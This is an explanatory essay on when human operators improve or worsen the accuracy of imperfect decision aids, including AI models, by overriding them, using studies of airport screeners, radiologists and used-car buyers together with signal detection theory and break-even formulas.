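# When human operators can improve on an imperfect decision aid by overriding it

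## What an override is and how to tell whether it helped

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or action, which a person may accept or reject. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and a program that advises a buyer whether a used car is overpriced. Nearly all decision aids make mistakes. A common reason to let a person make the final decision is that they may catch some of these mistakes, but this helps only if they catch more than they add.

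At some airports, an explosives detection system analyses the X-ray image of each bag and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. A screener looks at the same image and decides whether to send the bag for a search or let it through. The screener is the operator, the person who sees the aid's recommendation and makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. In this example, the screener overrides the system by letting through a bag with a frame or by sending a bag without one for a search.

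Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested this arrangement on professional screeners from an international airport. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which showed a bomb built into an electronic device. The aid framed 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images. When the devices lay in separate trays, screeners dismissed about 87% of the false alarms (roughly 30 of 34) but also 42% of the true ones (five of 12).

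Whether overriding helped depends on which errors one counts and on what one compares the result with. On the framed images, the screeners removed some 30 errors and added five. But overriding reduced the number of bombs found. The screeners found about nine of the 16, including the few unframed bombs they spotted themselves, whereas the aid alone had framed 12. A separate group of screeners, who worked on the same trays with no aid, found even fewer bombs than the screeners who had it.

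### Counting overrides

The aid's reliability is the share of its recommendations that are correct. Unaided accuracy is how often the operator is right without the aid, and joint accuracy is how often the final decision is right when the operator uses the aid.

Suppose an aid with 80% reliability handles 100 cases, each with two possible answers. It is right on 80 and wrong on 20. A correct override replaces one of the 20 wrong recommendations with the right answer. A harmful override replaces one of the 80 right recommendations with a wrong answer. Here are two imaginary operators who each override 15 times:

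| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 74 | 70 |
| Right recommendations rejected (harmful overrides) | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (correct overrides) | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 11 | 15 |
| Final decisions that are right | 83 | 75 |

The cases in which the operator follows the aid leave its score where it was, so only the overrides matter:

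joint accuracy = reliability + (correct overrides − harmful overrides) / number of cases

Operator A gains three cases on the aid and operator B loses five. (With three or more possible answers an override can also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes nothing in the count.)

Real operators can do much worse than B. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw photographs, specifications and a language model's verdict, on listings chosen so that the model was right exactly 75% of the time. Harmful overrides made up 20.8% of all decisions and correct overrides 9.7%. The formula gives a joint accuracy of 75 + 9.7 − 20.8, or about 64%, compared with the 75% expected from accepting every recommendation.

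### Two benchmarks

Suppose operators A and B would each get 70 cases right without the aid. With it, A gets 13 more right and B gets five more. A study that compared only aided with unaided people would report success for both, but it would not show that B's overrides lost part of the aid's potential benefit.

Comparing the joint accuracy of operator and aid with the operator's unaided accuracy shows whether the operator gains from having the aid. Comparing it with the accuracy of the aid alone shows whether the overrides help, because an operator who accepted every recommendation would be exactly as accurate as the aid. *Complementarity* means that joint accuracy is higher than that of either the aid or the operator alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls beating the unaided person "human augmentation" and beating both "human-AI synergy." *When Do Humans and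 Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines synergy the same way.

Comparing people who have an aid with people who don't can hide how little the people add to the aid. In an older experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Students with the aid handled 88.67 events correctly on average, about five more than the 83.68 handled by students without it. But the aid failed on only 12 events, staying silent on six and giving a wrong instruction on six, so a student who did exactly what it prompted would have scored 88. On average, the students' own contribution beyond following the aid was only two-thirds of an event.

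Skitka's breakdown shows where that small number comes from. The aided students were right on between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, and wrong on about five of the 88 on which it was correct. Some of those five errors were probably lapses of attention rather than deliberate rejections of the aid's advice, but they count the same. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate, so they could in principle have caught all 12 failures.

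Either benchmark can be missing from a study. Mishra and colleagues had no unaided group, so they could show that overriding hurt, but not whether people did better with the aid than they would have alone. One remedy is to ask each person for a first answer before showing the recommendation. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, did this with 46 people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They also noted that after repeated exposure to an aid, people's first answers may already be influenced by it and so no longer measure what they would do alone.

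Outside the laboratory, the harder part is finding out what the right decision was. A bag that the screener lets through usually flies unopened, so a harmful override goes undetected. Airports get around this by inserting stored images of weapons and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and by sending testers through with dummy bombs.

### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two ways of handling an aid badly come from a 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, of the Honeywell Technology Center. They defined *misuse* as overreliance on automation and *disuse* as its neglect or underuse. Deciding whether someone relies on an aid too much or too little requires a standard. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) supply one in *A Framework of Automation Use*, where a rational decision maker relies on the aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses.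 By that standard, misuse is following the aid more than its quality warrants, and disuse is following it less.

Much of the recent literature applies similar terms to single decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for instance, over-reliance means accepting a piece of incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting a piece of correct advice. An operator who knows nothing about a case except that the aid is right 80% of the time should accept its answer, and will be wrong in 20 cases out of 100. Each of those 20 counts as over-reliance in the case-by-case sense, but none is misuse, because the operator had no better policy available.

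Rates can mislead here too. In the used-car experiment, people used the model too little overall (disuse), even though they accepted 61% of its wrong recommendations and rejected only 28% of its right ones. Right recommendations were three times as common, so rejecting them produced 20.8 errors per 100 decisions, compared with 15.3 from accepting wrong ones. Fewer than a third of the overrides were correct.

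### Why most alarms can be false when the aid is usually right

Reliability is an average over everything the aid recommends, but an operator responds to one recommendation at a time. The screener sees either a red frame or no frame. The relevant measure is therefore *predictive value*, the probability that this particular kind of recommendation is correct.

Take an aid that catches 90% of threats and clears 90% of safe bags, and suppose that 2% of bags hold a threat. Of 1,000 bags, 20 are dangerous and the aid raises the alarm on 18. The other 980 are safe, and it raises the alarm on 98 of those as well. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are true:

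predictive value of an alarm = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.155

So about 15.5% of the alarms are true, although the aid is right on 900 of the 1,000 bags. Of its 884 all-clears, 882 (99.8%) are correct.

People often misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct. In a standard medical example, retold by von Felten and colleagues, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians often give the test's detection rate instead, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds have low predictive value when the danger is rare enough, so designing a better detector helps less than one might think. They add that operators often respond to such warnings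 slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

The example also shows a weakness in counting overrides. A screener who dismisses all 116 alarms without looking makes 98 correct overrides and 18 harmful ones. Joint accuracy rises from the aid's 90% to 98%, but all 20 threats get on the plane. Counting overrides this way gives a missed bomb and a needless search equal weight. Where the danger is rare and one error is much worse than the other, one has to look at misses and false alarms separately, as Huegli and colleagues did for bombs.

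### Sensitivity and the cutoff

An aid can raise few false alarms because it separates danger from safety well, or because it seldom raises any alarm. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two cases. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the theory as it applies to decision aids.

A horizontal line represents the strength of evidence for a threat, from weak on the left to strong on the right. Above it are two bell-shaped curves, the left one showing how the evidence is distributed for safe bags and the right one for dangerous bags. The curves overlap because a lump of explosive without wires or a battery can look like any other organic mass. The judge answers "threat" when the evidence falls to the right of a point on the line called the *cutoff*, and "safe" when it falls to the left. The hit rate is the share of dangerous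 bags to the right of the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe bags to the right of it. Moving the cutoff left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks. It stays the same wherever the post stands:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, so the aid with the 90% figures has a d′ of about 2.56. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and Bartlett and McCarley describe 5 as near perfect. The formula assumes that both hills are bell-shaped and equally wide. It also applies to people, so an operator has a sensitivity and a cutoff too.

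*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) compares three simulated explosives detectors, and the comparison shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. The hit rates, false-alarm rates and predictive values below come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security. The d′ values follow from the formula, and the reliability column assumes explosives in about 9% of bags, the share the predictive values imply.

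| Simulated aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Predictive value of an alarm | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | about 81% |
| Low false alarm | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | about 92% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | about 88% |

The first two aids have the same sensitivity (d′) and differ only in their cutoffs. The risk-based aid is in effect the state-of-the-art aid used on a quarter of the bags. It misses four in five explosives but is more reliable than the state-of-the-art aid, because most bags are safe and it rarely flags them. Hügli and colleagues concluded that d′ and predictive value together describe an aid better than accuracy alone.

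### Justified confidence

Operators usually have some degree of confidence that they are right when they override a recommendation. That confidence is *justified* when it matches how often overrides made with that confidence are correct. For example, if an operator feels 70% sure of each of 50 overrides, about 35 of them should be correct.

Justified confidence in an override is narrower than an accurate opinion of the aid, because it concerns a particular recommendation. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. An operator may know that an aid is right 80% of the time but have no idea which recommendations are wrong. That operator's trust is well calibrated, but they have no justified confidence in any override.

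When there are two possible answers and either error would be equally bad, an override is worth making if its chance of being right is above one half. That chance depends on how well the operator can tell the aid's good recommendations from its bad ones and on whether there is time to find evidence that the aid lacked. To check whether operators' certainty matches their chance of being right, researchers need that certainty stated as a probability and the correct answer for each case. Huegli and colleagues had screeners rate their confidence in every decision from 1 (not confident) to 5 (very confident). These ratings can show whether a screener was surer of one override than another, but a 4 does not correspond to a specific probability.

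## How well an operator must tell good advice from bad

Suppose an operator who gets 60% of cases right alone receives an aid that gets 70% right, and follows it when it looks right but ignores it when it looks wrong. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) showed with a short probability argument that this operator may well be less accurate with the aid than without it.

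In their example, the operator considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but cannot tell good advice from bad, and so is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one. After rejecting a recommendation, the operator has to solve the problem in the remaining time, and succeeds in only 40% of cases.

joint accuracy = (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.55

Always accepting the advice would have given 70%, and never looking at it would have given 60%.

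Part of the loss comes from replacing an answer that has a 70% chance of being right with one that has a smaller chance. This alone makes considering the advice worse than always accepting it, but not worse than ignoring it. If the operator were still right 60% of the time after a rejection, joint accuracy would be 65%. The rest of the loss comes from lost time, which lowers accuracy after a rejection to 40%. At that accuracy, an operator who accepts at random must accept two-thirds of the recommendations to match the 60% accuracy of ignoring the aid. Lehner and colleagues chose the 40% for illustration, without measurements, so their example shows that considering advice can be worse than ignoring it, but not how often this happens.

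When there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong one is left with the right one, but rejecting advice at random still does harm. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of a person who accepts 70% of the recommendations from an aid that is right 70% of the time. If the person has no idea which recommendations are wrong, they will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, even though their acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy.

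### Can people tell at all?

Lehner and colleagues argued that one should not assume, without strong reasons, that people accept good advice more often than bad. If operators could pick out the aid's mistakes before working on the problem themselves, they would be outperforming an aid that solves the problem more accurately than they do.

An operator who is worse at a task than the aid can still tell its good advice from bad to some extent, but that alone doesn't make overriding it worthwhile. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the operator is right 60% of the time, with errors independent of the aid's. If the operator rejects every recommendation that differs from their own answer, they accept 60% of the right recommendations and only 40% of the wrong ones. But they also end up with their own answer every time, so they are still right only 60% of the time. To do better, they have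 to be selective about which disagreements to act on.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. Someone who cannot find the way through a maze can still see that a proposed route runs through a wall.

Lehner and colleagues also considered the objection that nobody would second-guess an aid more accurate than they are. They thought it unlikely that people would hand over their decisions to an algorithm they know makes mistakes. Another objection was that operators may learn something from studying the advice even when they reject it, for example if an expert system lists the rules that led to its conclusion. Lehner and colleagues answered that a designer could show operators the same analysis without a recommendation, so this benefit doesn't depend on the recommendation.

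### What some discrimination buys

In principle, selective overriding could raise accuracy well above the aid's 70%. If the aid and the operator, who is right 60% of the time, make their errors independently, at least one of them is right in 88% of cases.

Suppose the operator now accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, with everything else as before. In 100 cases, the operator accepts 49 of the 70 right recommendations and rejects the other 21, along with 21 of the 30 wrong ones. The operator then solves those 42 problems at 40% accuracy, which adds about 17 right answers and brings joint accuracy to 66%.

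Lehner and colleagues describe this as more than making up for the losses from evaluating the advice. That is true compared with the operator's own 60%, but accepting everything would still do four points better. They point out that part of the gain comes from accepting more advice. The operator now accepts 58% of recommendations instead of 50%, and accepting 58% at random would give about 57%.

In the next example, the operator does beat both benchmarks, but the aid is much weaker and the operator is much better at telling good advice from bad. The aid is right 55% of the time, and the operator accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones, which gives a joint accuracy of 68%.

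To help operators tell good advice from bad, Lehner and colleagues suggested teaching them roughly how the aid works and having the aid flag cases where its advice is doubtful, such as those with a lot of missing data.

### The break-even condition

The same formula can be used to calculate how well an operator must tell right recommendations from wrong ones to improve on the aid. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *a* the chance that the operator accepts a right recommendation, *b* the chance that they accept a wrong one, and *h* their accuracy after a rejection.

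joint accuracy = ar + h(1 − a)r + h(1 − b)(1 − r)

The middle term covers right recommendations that the operator rejects and then arrives at anyway. (These don't count as overrides, since the final decision matches the recommendation.) Subtracting *r* leaves what the operator adds to the aid:

h(1 − b)(1 − r) − (1 − h)(1 − a)r

This is the rate of correct overrides minus the rate of harmful ones. It is positive when

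(1 − b)/(1 − a) > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − h)/h]

The left side is the operator's rejection ratio, which is how many times more likely they are to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. The right side is the threshold the ratio must exceed. The operator who accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad has a ratio of 2.3 against a threshold of 3.5, so they do worse than the 70% aid. Without the loss of time (*h* = 0.6), the threshold would be 1.6 and the same operator would exceed it. In the example with the 55% aid, the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 1.8.

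In a two-answer task, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer and rejecting a right one never does. The bar is then simply r/(1 − r), the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. It climbs steeply as the aid improves:

| Reliability | Bar for the rejection ratio | Share of right recommendations the operator can afford to reject if they catch half the wrong ones | Overrides per 100 cases above which beating the aid is impossible |
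|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% | 80 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% | 60 |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 10 |

Schoeffer and colleagues showed that an operator who overrides more than twice as many recommendations as the aid gets wrong always does more harm than good, even if they catch every error. The last column follows from this result.

Doctors use the same kind of ratio to judge diagnostic tests. The clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* defines the likelihood ratio of a positive result as its probability in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in a person without it. Here the disease corresponds to an error by the aid, and the positive result to the operator's decision to reject the aid's advice. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that the aid is wrong gives the odds that an override is right. If the ratio is 6, overrides are right 60% of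 the time when the aid is 80% reliable, but only 24% of the time when it is 95% reliable. The operator is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but the more reliable aid makes fewer of them.

Catching most of the aid's errors may not be enough, because the outcome depends on the ratio. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives counts from several medical studies that can be used to check this. In one, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated aid that was right 80% of the time. They rejected 66% of its wrong recommendations, but also 20% of its right ones. Their ratio was 3.3, below the 4.1 needed to improve on the aid, and their final accuracy was 77%. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from video clips with an aid that was right 73% of the time. They rejected only 42% of its wrong recommendations, but only 5.5% of its right ones. Their ratio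 was 7.6, above the 2.7 needed, and their final accuracy was 80%.

The endoscopists also beat their own score of 77% from before they saw the recommendations. An operator who clears the bar outperforms the aid but may not outperform their own unaided score. The same paper proves that if the aid is more accurate than the person, and the person always keeps their answer when the aid agrees with it, beating the aid is enough for complementarity. If the person is more accurate, complementarity depends on whether they are right more often than wrong when they switch to the aid's answer.

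The used-car buyers described earlier needed a ratio of 3 with their 75% model, and they fell well short. Those who saw only the model's overall verdict had a ratio of about 1.4. Another group in Mishra and colleagues' study also saw explanations and separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. Their joint accuracy was higher (66.9% compared with 61.8%), but their ratio was still only about 1.6, and mostly they just followed the model more often.

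### When one error is worse than the other

The bar so far assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a harmful override is *k* times as bad as leaving a wrong recommendation in place, the bar is *k* times as high. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a radiologist deciding whether to report a disease. The radiologist should report it when the odds that it is present exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should report the disease whenever its probability is above 10%.

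Whether it is worse to override the aid wrongly or to follow it wrongly depends on the kind of recommendation. Each kind therefore needs its own bar, calculated from its predictive value (the share of those recommendations that are correct) instead of the aid's overall reliability. The imaginary airport aid described earlier raised 116 alarms, 18 of them true, and gave 884 all-clears, 882 of them correct. If both errors were equally bad, the bar for dismissing an alarm would be 18/98, or about 0.18. Even blind dismissal would clear it, because an operator who dismisses true and false alarms at the same rate has a ratio of 1. The bar for searching a bag that the aid had cleared would be 882/2, or 441.

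If missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a needless search, the bar for dismissing an alarm rises to about 18, and the bar for searching a cleared bag falls to 4.4. A screener who dismisses 90% of the false alarms then improves on the aid only if they dismiss less than about 5% of the true ones.

The screeners Huegli and colleagues tested dismissed about 30 false alarms and five true ones. By that count, dismissing them was worthwhile only if missing a bomb is less than six times as bad as doing a needless search.

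### The cost of checking

In Lehner, Mullin and Cohen's example, time spent on evaluating advice lowers the operator's accuracy on the same case. It can also simply take time away from other work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this for a worker who checks an AI system's drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute of checking therefore finds less than the one before. An error that the worker finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that slips through costs *c* minutes later on. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above

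κ/(c − R)

If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, checking saves time only when the aid's error rate is above 0.85%. If a missed error took only 60 minutes to deal with, this threshold would rise to 10%, and checking a 90% reliable aid would take as much time as it saved.

Above the threshold, the best checking time depends on the aid's error rate. In the 600-minute example, it is about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. The share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% in both cases. For a worker who checks optimally, a better aid therefore saves time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the aid's error rate falls below the threshold.

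Trusting the aid too much is also worse than trusting it too little. When more than 8.5% of drafts contain errors, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses about seven minutes.

Lijo's worker never spoils a correct draft, and so never makes the harmful overrides that are the main problem in Lehner, Mullin and Cohen's analysis. Real operators sometimes override good advice as well as accept bad advice, so these figures overstate the case for checking a very reliable aid.

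Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do the task alone, accept the AI's output unchecked, or check it. They too assume that checking has diminishing returns. They found that a small difference in workers' ability to detect errors can switch the best choice between checking the output and accepting all of it. The worker's best choice may also be bad for the employer if the worker does the checking but the employer bears most of the losses from errors.

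### When operators know their own strengths

Operators may be better at judging their own abilities than the aid's. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen imagine someone who first looks at the problem and predicts whether they would solve it. If they expect to succeed, they ignore the aid, and otherwise they accept whatever it recommends. Suppose these predictions are right 70% of the time, and the aid and operator are again 70% and 60% accurate. Of the 60 cases in 100 that the operator would get right, they keep 42 and leave 18 to the aid. They also leave it 28 of the 40 that they would get wrong. The aid solves 70% of these 46 cases:

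joint accuracy = 0.42 + 0.7 × (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.742

This beats both the aid and the operator alone, but it assumes that the prediction takes no time and that the aid does equally well on the problems the operator finds hard.

The independence assumption matters just as much for an operator who sees the recommendation and disagrees. Take a two-answer task in which the operator is 90% sure of an answer and an 80% reliable aid recommends the other one. If their errors are independent, the operator's chance of being right falls to 69%, so overriding is still worthwhile. In general, the operator should override when their confidence is higher than the aid's reliability.

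If the errors are not independent, this rule can fail badly. For example, an operator might feel 80% sure in each of 100 cases and be right in 80. If the aid disagrees only on the 20 cases the operator gets wrong, every override would be harmful, even though the operator's confidence was accurate across the 100 cases.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn two parties' probabilities into a decision between two possible answers, where each party's probabilities match how often it is right. They proved that any such rule does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it practically always defers to the same party. The exception is an operator who overrides only when completely certain, and whose certainty is never mistaken. Doing better than that requires knowing how the two parties' errors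 are related.

### How much shared errors matter

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen thought that shared errors made little difference. They returned to the operator who accepts 70% of right and 30% of wrong recommendations, and assumed that this operator could solve only problems that the aid also solved. Joint accuracy was 0.67, compared with the 0.68 they reported for independent errors. They called the effect "small, but negative" and left it out of the rest of their analysis.

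The comparison doesn't support this. The inputs for the independent case actually give 0.66, the figure they print earlier in the paper, so on their own numbers sharing errors would seem to help slightly. The reason is that the two cases differ in another way. The independent case assumes that the operator's accuracy falls to 40% after a rejection, while the shared case assumes that it stays at 60%. Holding that accuracy fixed gives a different picture:

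| Operator's accuracy without regard to the aid | Joint accuracy, independent errors | Joint accuracy, operator solves only what the aid solves |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (time lost) | 66% | 61% |
| 60% (no time lost) | 74.2% | 67% |

So shared errors cost five to seven points. With no time lost, they also decide whether the operator beats the 70% aid. (The 74.2% is the same as for the operator who predicts their own success, because with independent errors it makes no difference whether one starts from the aid's answers or the operator's.)

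*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines the "opportunity" as the cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong, and the "risk" as those in which the AI is right and the human wrong. For an operator who falls back on their own answer after a rejection to improve on the aid, the rejection ratio must exceed the risk divided by the opportunity. With independent errors and no time lost, the opportunity is 18 cases in 100 and the risk 28, so the ratio must exceed about 1.6. If the operator solves only cases the aid also solves, the risk falls to 10 in 100, but the opportunity is zero. Even an operator who spotted all of the aid's errors could not improve on it then, because they would have no right answers to replace them with.

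Between these extremes, the operator with the 70% and 30% acceptance rates needs to know the right answer in at least a quarter of the cases that the aid gets wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that the more the human's and the AI's information overlap, the narrower the range of AI ability at which the pair can outperform either one alone. Despite the faulty comparison, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen sensibly concluded that designers may be making a mistake if they build an aid to imitate human experts.

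Shared information is a practical problem in radiology, where the doctor and the AI look at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own readings. Given these mistakes, the best policy was to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

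## What extra time and separate evidence can add

The examples so far used assumed rates for how often an operator accepts right and wrong recommendations. In practice, these rates depend on what the operator can find out about the case without the aid, and on how strong that evidence has to be before they reject the aid's answer. One can calculate both with signal detection theory, and so work out the most a given operator could add to a given aid.

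### How much contrary evidence to demand

Robinson and Sorkin proposed the usual model, the *contingent cutoff* model, in 1985, and Bartlett and McCarley describe it. After the aid gives its answer, the operator looks at the case and applies one cutoff if the aid has raised an alarm and another if it hasn't. An alarm moves the cutoff left, making the operator readier to answer "threat", and an all-clear moves it right.

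The best cutoff follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability of a threat given what the aid has just recommended. After an alarm, this is the alarm's predictive value. Let *x* be the strength of the operator's own evidence, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two peaks. If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, evidence of strength *x* multiplies the odds of a threat by e^(d′x). The odds start at p/(1 − p), and they rise above even when *x* is greater than

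cutoff = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When *p* is above one half, the cutoff is negative, so the operator should answer "threat" even if their own evidence points slightly toward "no threat". The higher *p* is, the more contrary evidence they need before dismissing the alarm.

*Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with diagnostic aids, gives the resulting hit and false-alarm rates. Here *H* and *F* are the aid's own hit and false-alarm rates, and c₊ and c₋ are the operator's cutoffs after an alarm and after an all-clear. Φ is the inverse of the function z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share.

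joint hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

joint false-alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋)

In each line, the first product covers cases where the aid raised an alarm, and the second covers the rest. The formulas assume that the operator and the aid err independently.

The imaginary airport aid described earlier found 18 of 20 threats in 1,000 bags and raised 98 false alarms. Suppose the screener has a d′ of 2, and missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a needless search. That weighting moves both cutoffs left by ln(100)/d′, or about 2.3. The screener then dismisses about 32 of the false alarms and almost none of the true ones. The screener also searches about 37 of the 884 bags the aid cleared and finds one of the two threats it missed. Together, the screener and the aid find 19 threats and make about 102 needless searches. Working alone with the best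 cutoff for the same weighting, the screener would find 18 threats and make about 255 needless searches.

### What the operator's own evidence is worth

The calculation is simpler when both states are equally likely, both errors are equally bad, and the aid is equally accurate on each state. The predictive value of either recommendation then equals the aid's reliability. As in the earlier two-answer example, the operator should override only when their confidence based on their own evidence exceeds that reliability. The table shows the best joint accuracy this rule can achieve.

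| Operator's d′ | Accuracy alone | With a 60% reliable aid | With a 93% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 97.3% |

The 60% aid adds at most 1.4 percentage points to the operator's own accuracy. With the 93% aid, an operator with a d′ of 1 adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the aid's accuracy. This operator has some information about every case but is almost never 93% sure of an answer, so when the aid is wrong, their evidence is strong enough to reject its answer only about 2% of the time. That figure is 38% for an operator with a d′ of 2 and 74% for one with a d′ of 3.

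How often an operator should override therefore depends heavily on the aid's accuracy. At a d′ of 2, the best policy overrides about 38% of recommendations from an aid that is right 60% of the time, but under 4% from one that is right 93% of the time. Even under this policy, more than a quarter of the overrides of the more accurate aid are harmful, so an occasional harmful override doesn't show that an operator is using the aid badly.

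Operators lose accuracy when they fail to adjust to a better aid. An operator with a d′ of 2 who treats the 93% aid as if it were only 60% reliable is 88% accurate, five points below what they would get by accepting all of the aid's judgments. Bartlett and McCarley note that people usually move their cutoffs in the right direction, but not far enough.

### When the aid shows how strong its evidence is

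An aid that only says yes or no discards information. A bag that barely exceeds the aid's cutoff gets the same red frame as one that almost certainly holds a bomb. If the aid reports the strength of its evidence instead, the operator can add it to their own, weighting each in proportion to its sensitivity. Bartlett and McCarley call this optimal weighting. With independent errors, it gives the highest joint sensitivity possible:

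joint d′ = √(d′operator² + d′aid²)

The 93% aid has a d′ of about 2.95. If it shared its graded evidence, the best joint accuracies in the last column of the table would rise to 94.0%, 96.3% and 98.2%. For the operator with a d′ of 2, errors would fall from 5.3 to 3.7 per 100 cases. The 60% aid has a d′ of only 0.51, so sharing its evidence would add less than one percentage point to the joint accuracy in every row.

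*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates how much a yes-or-no aid can contribute if its designer chooses its cutoff to suit the operator. When the operator and the aid both have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, their best joint d′ is about 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid gave graded evidence. When the operator's d′ is 1 and the aid's is 2, the best joint d′ is about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. The gain from combining them is largest when they are about equally sensitive.

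Graded evidence helps only if the operator weights it properly. An operator with a d′ of 1 who gives their own evidence the same weight as evidence from the 93%-accurate aid would be right 91.9% of the time, less often than the aid alone.

Bartlett and McCarley also describe cruder ways of combining two judgements. If an operator with a d′ of 2 uses the 93% aid and settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, joint accuracy is 88.6%, halfway between the operator's accuracy and the aid's. If the operator goes with the aid's answer 93% of the time and their own answer otherwise, joint accuracy is 92.4%. Always deferring to the aid gives 93%, which is better than both, and the operator needs to know only that the aid is more accurate than they are.

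### How sensitivity grows with time

Extra time helps when it brings in more evidence. In a common model of quick perceptual decisions, evidence accumulates as a running total. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* applies this model to monkeys judging which way a pattern is moving. At each moment the total moves a little towards the right answer, and random noise, independent from moment to moment, pushes it up or down. Over a time *t*, the steady movement adds up in proportion to *t*, but the noise partly cancels out, so its spread grows only in proportion to √t. Sensitivity is the steady movement divided by the spread of the noise, so it grows in proportion to t/√t, which is √t.

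Four times as long therefore doubles d′, and nine times as long triples it. If an operator reaches a d′ of 1 after 10 seconds, they reach 2 after 40 seconds and 3 after 90. The rows of the table can then be read as 10, 40 and 90 seconds of looking:

| Time spent looking | Points added to the 60% aid | Points added to the 93% aid |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | 10.5 | 0.04 |
| Next 30 seconds | 14.1 | 1.6 |
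| Next 50 seconds | 8.9 | 2.6 |

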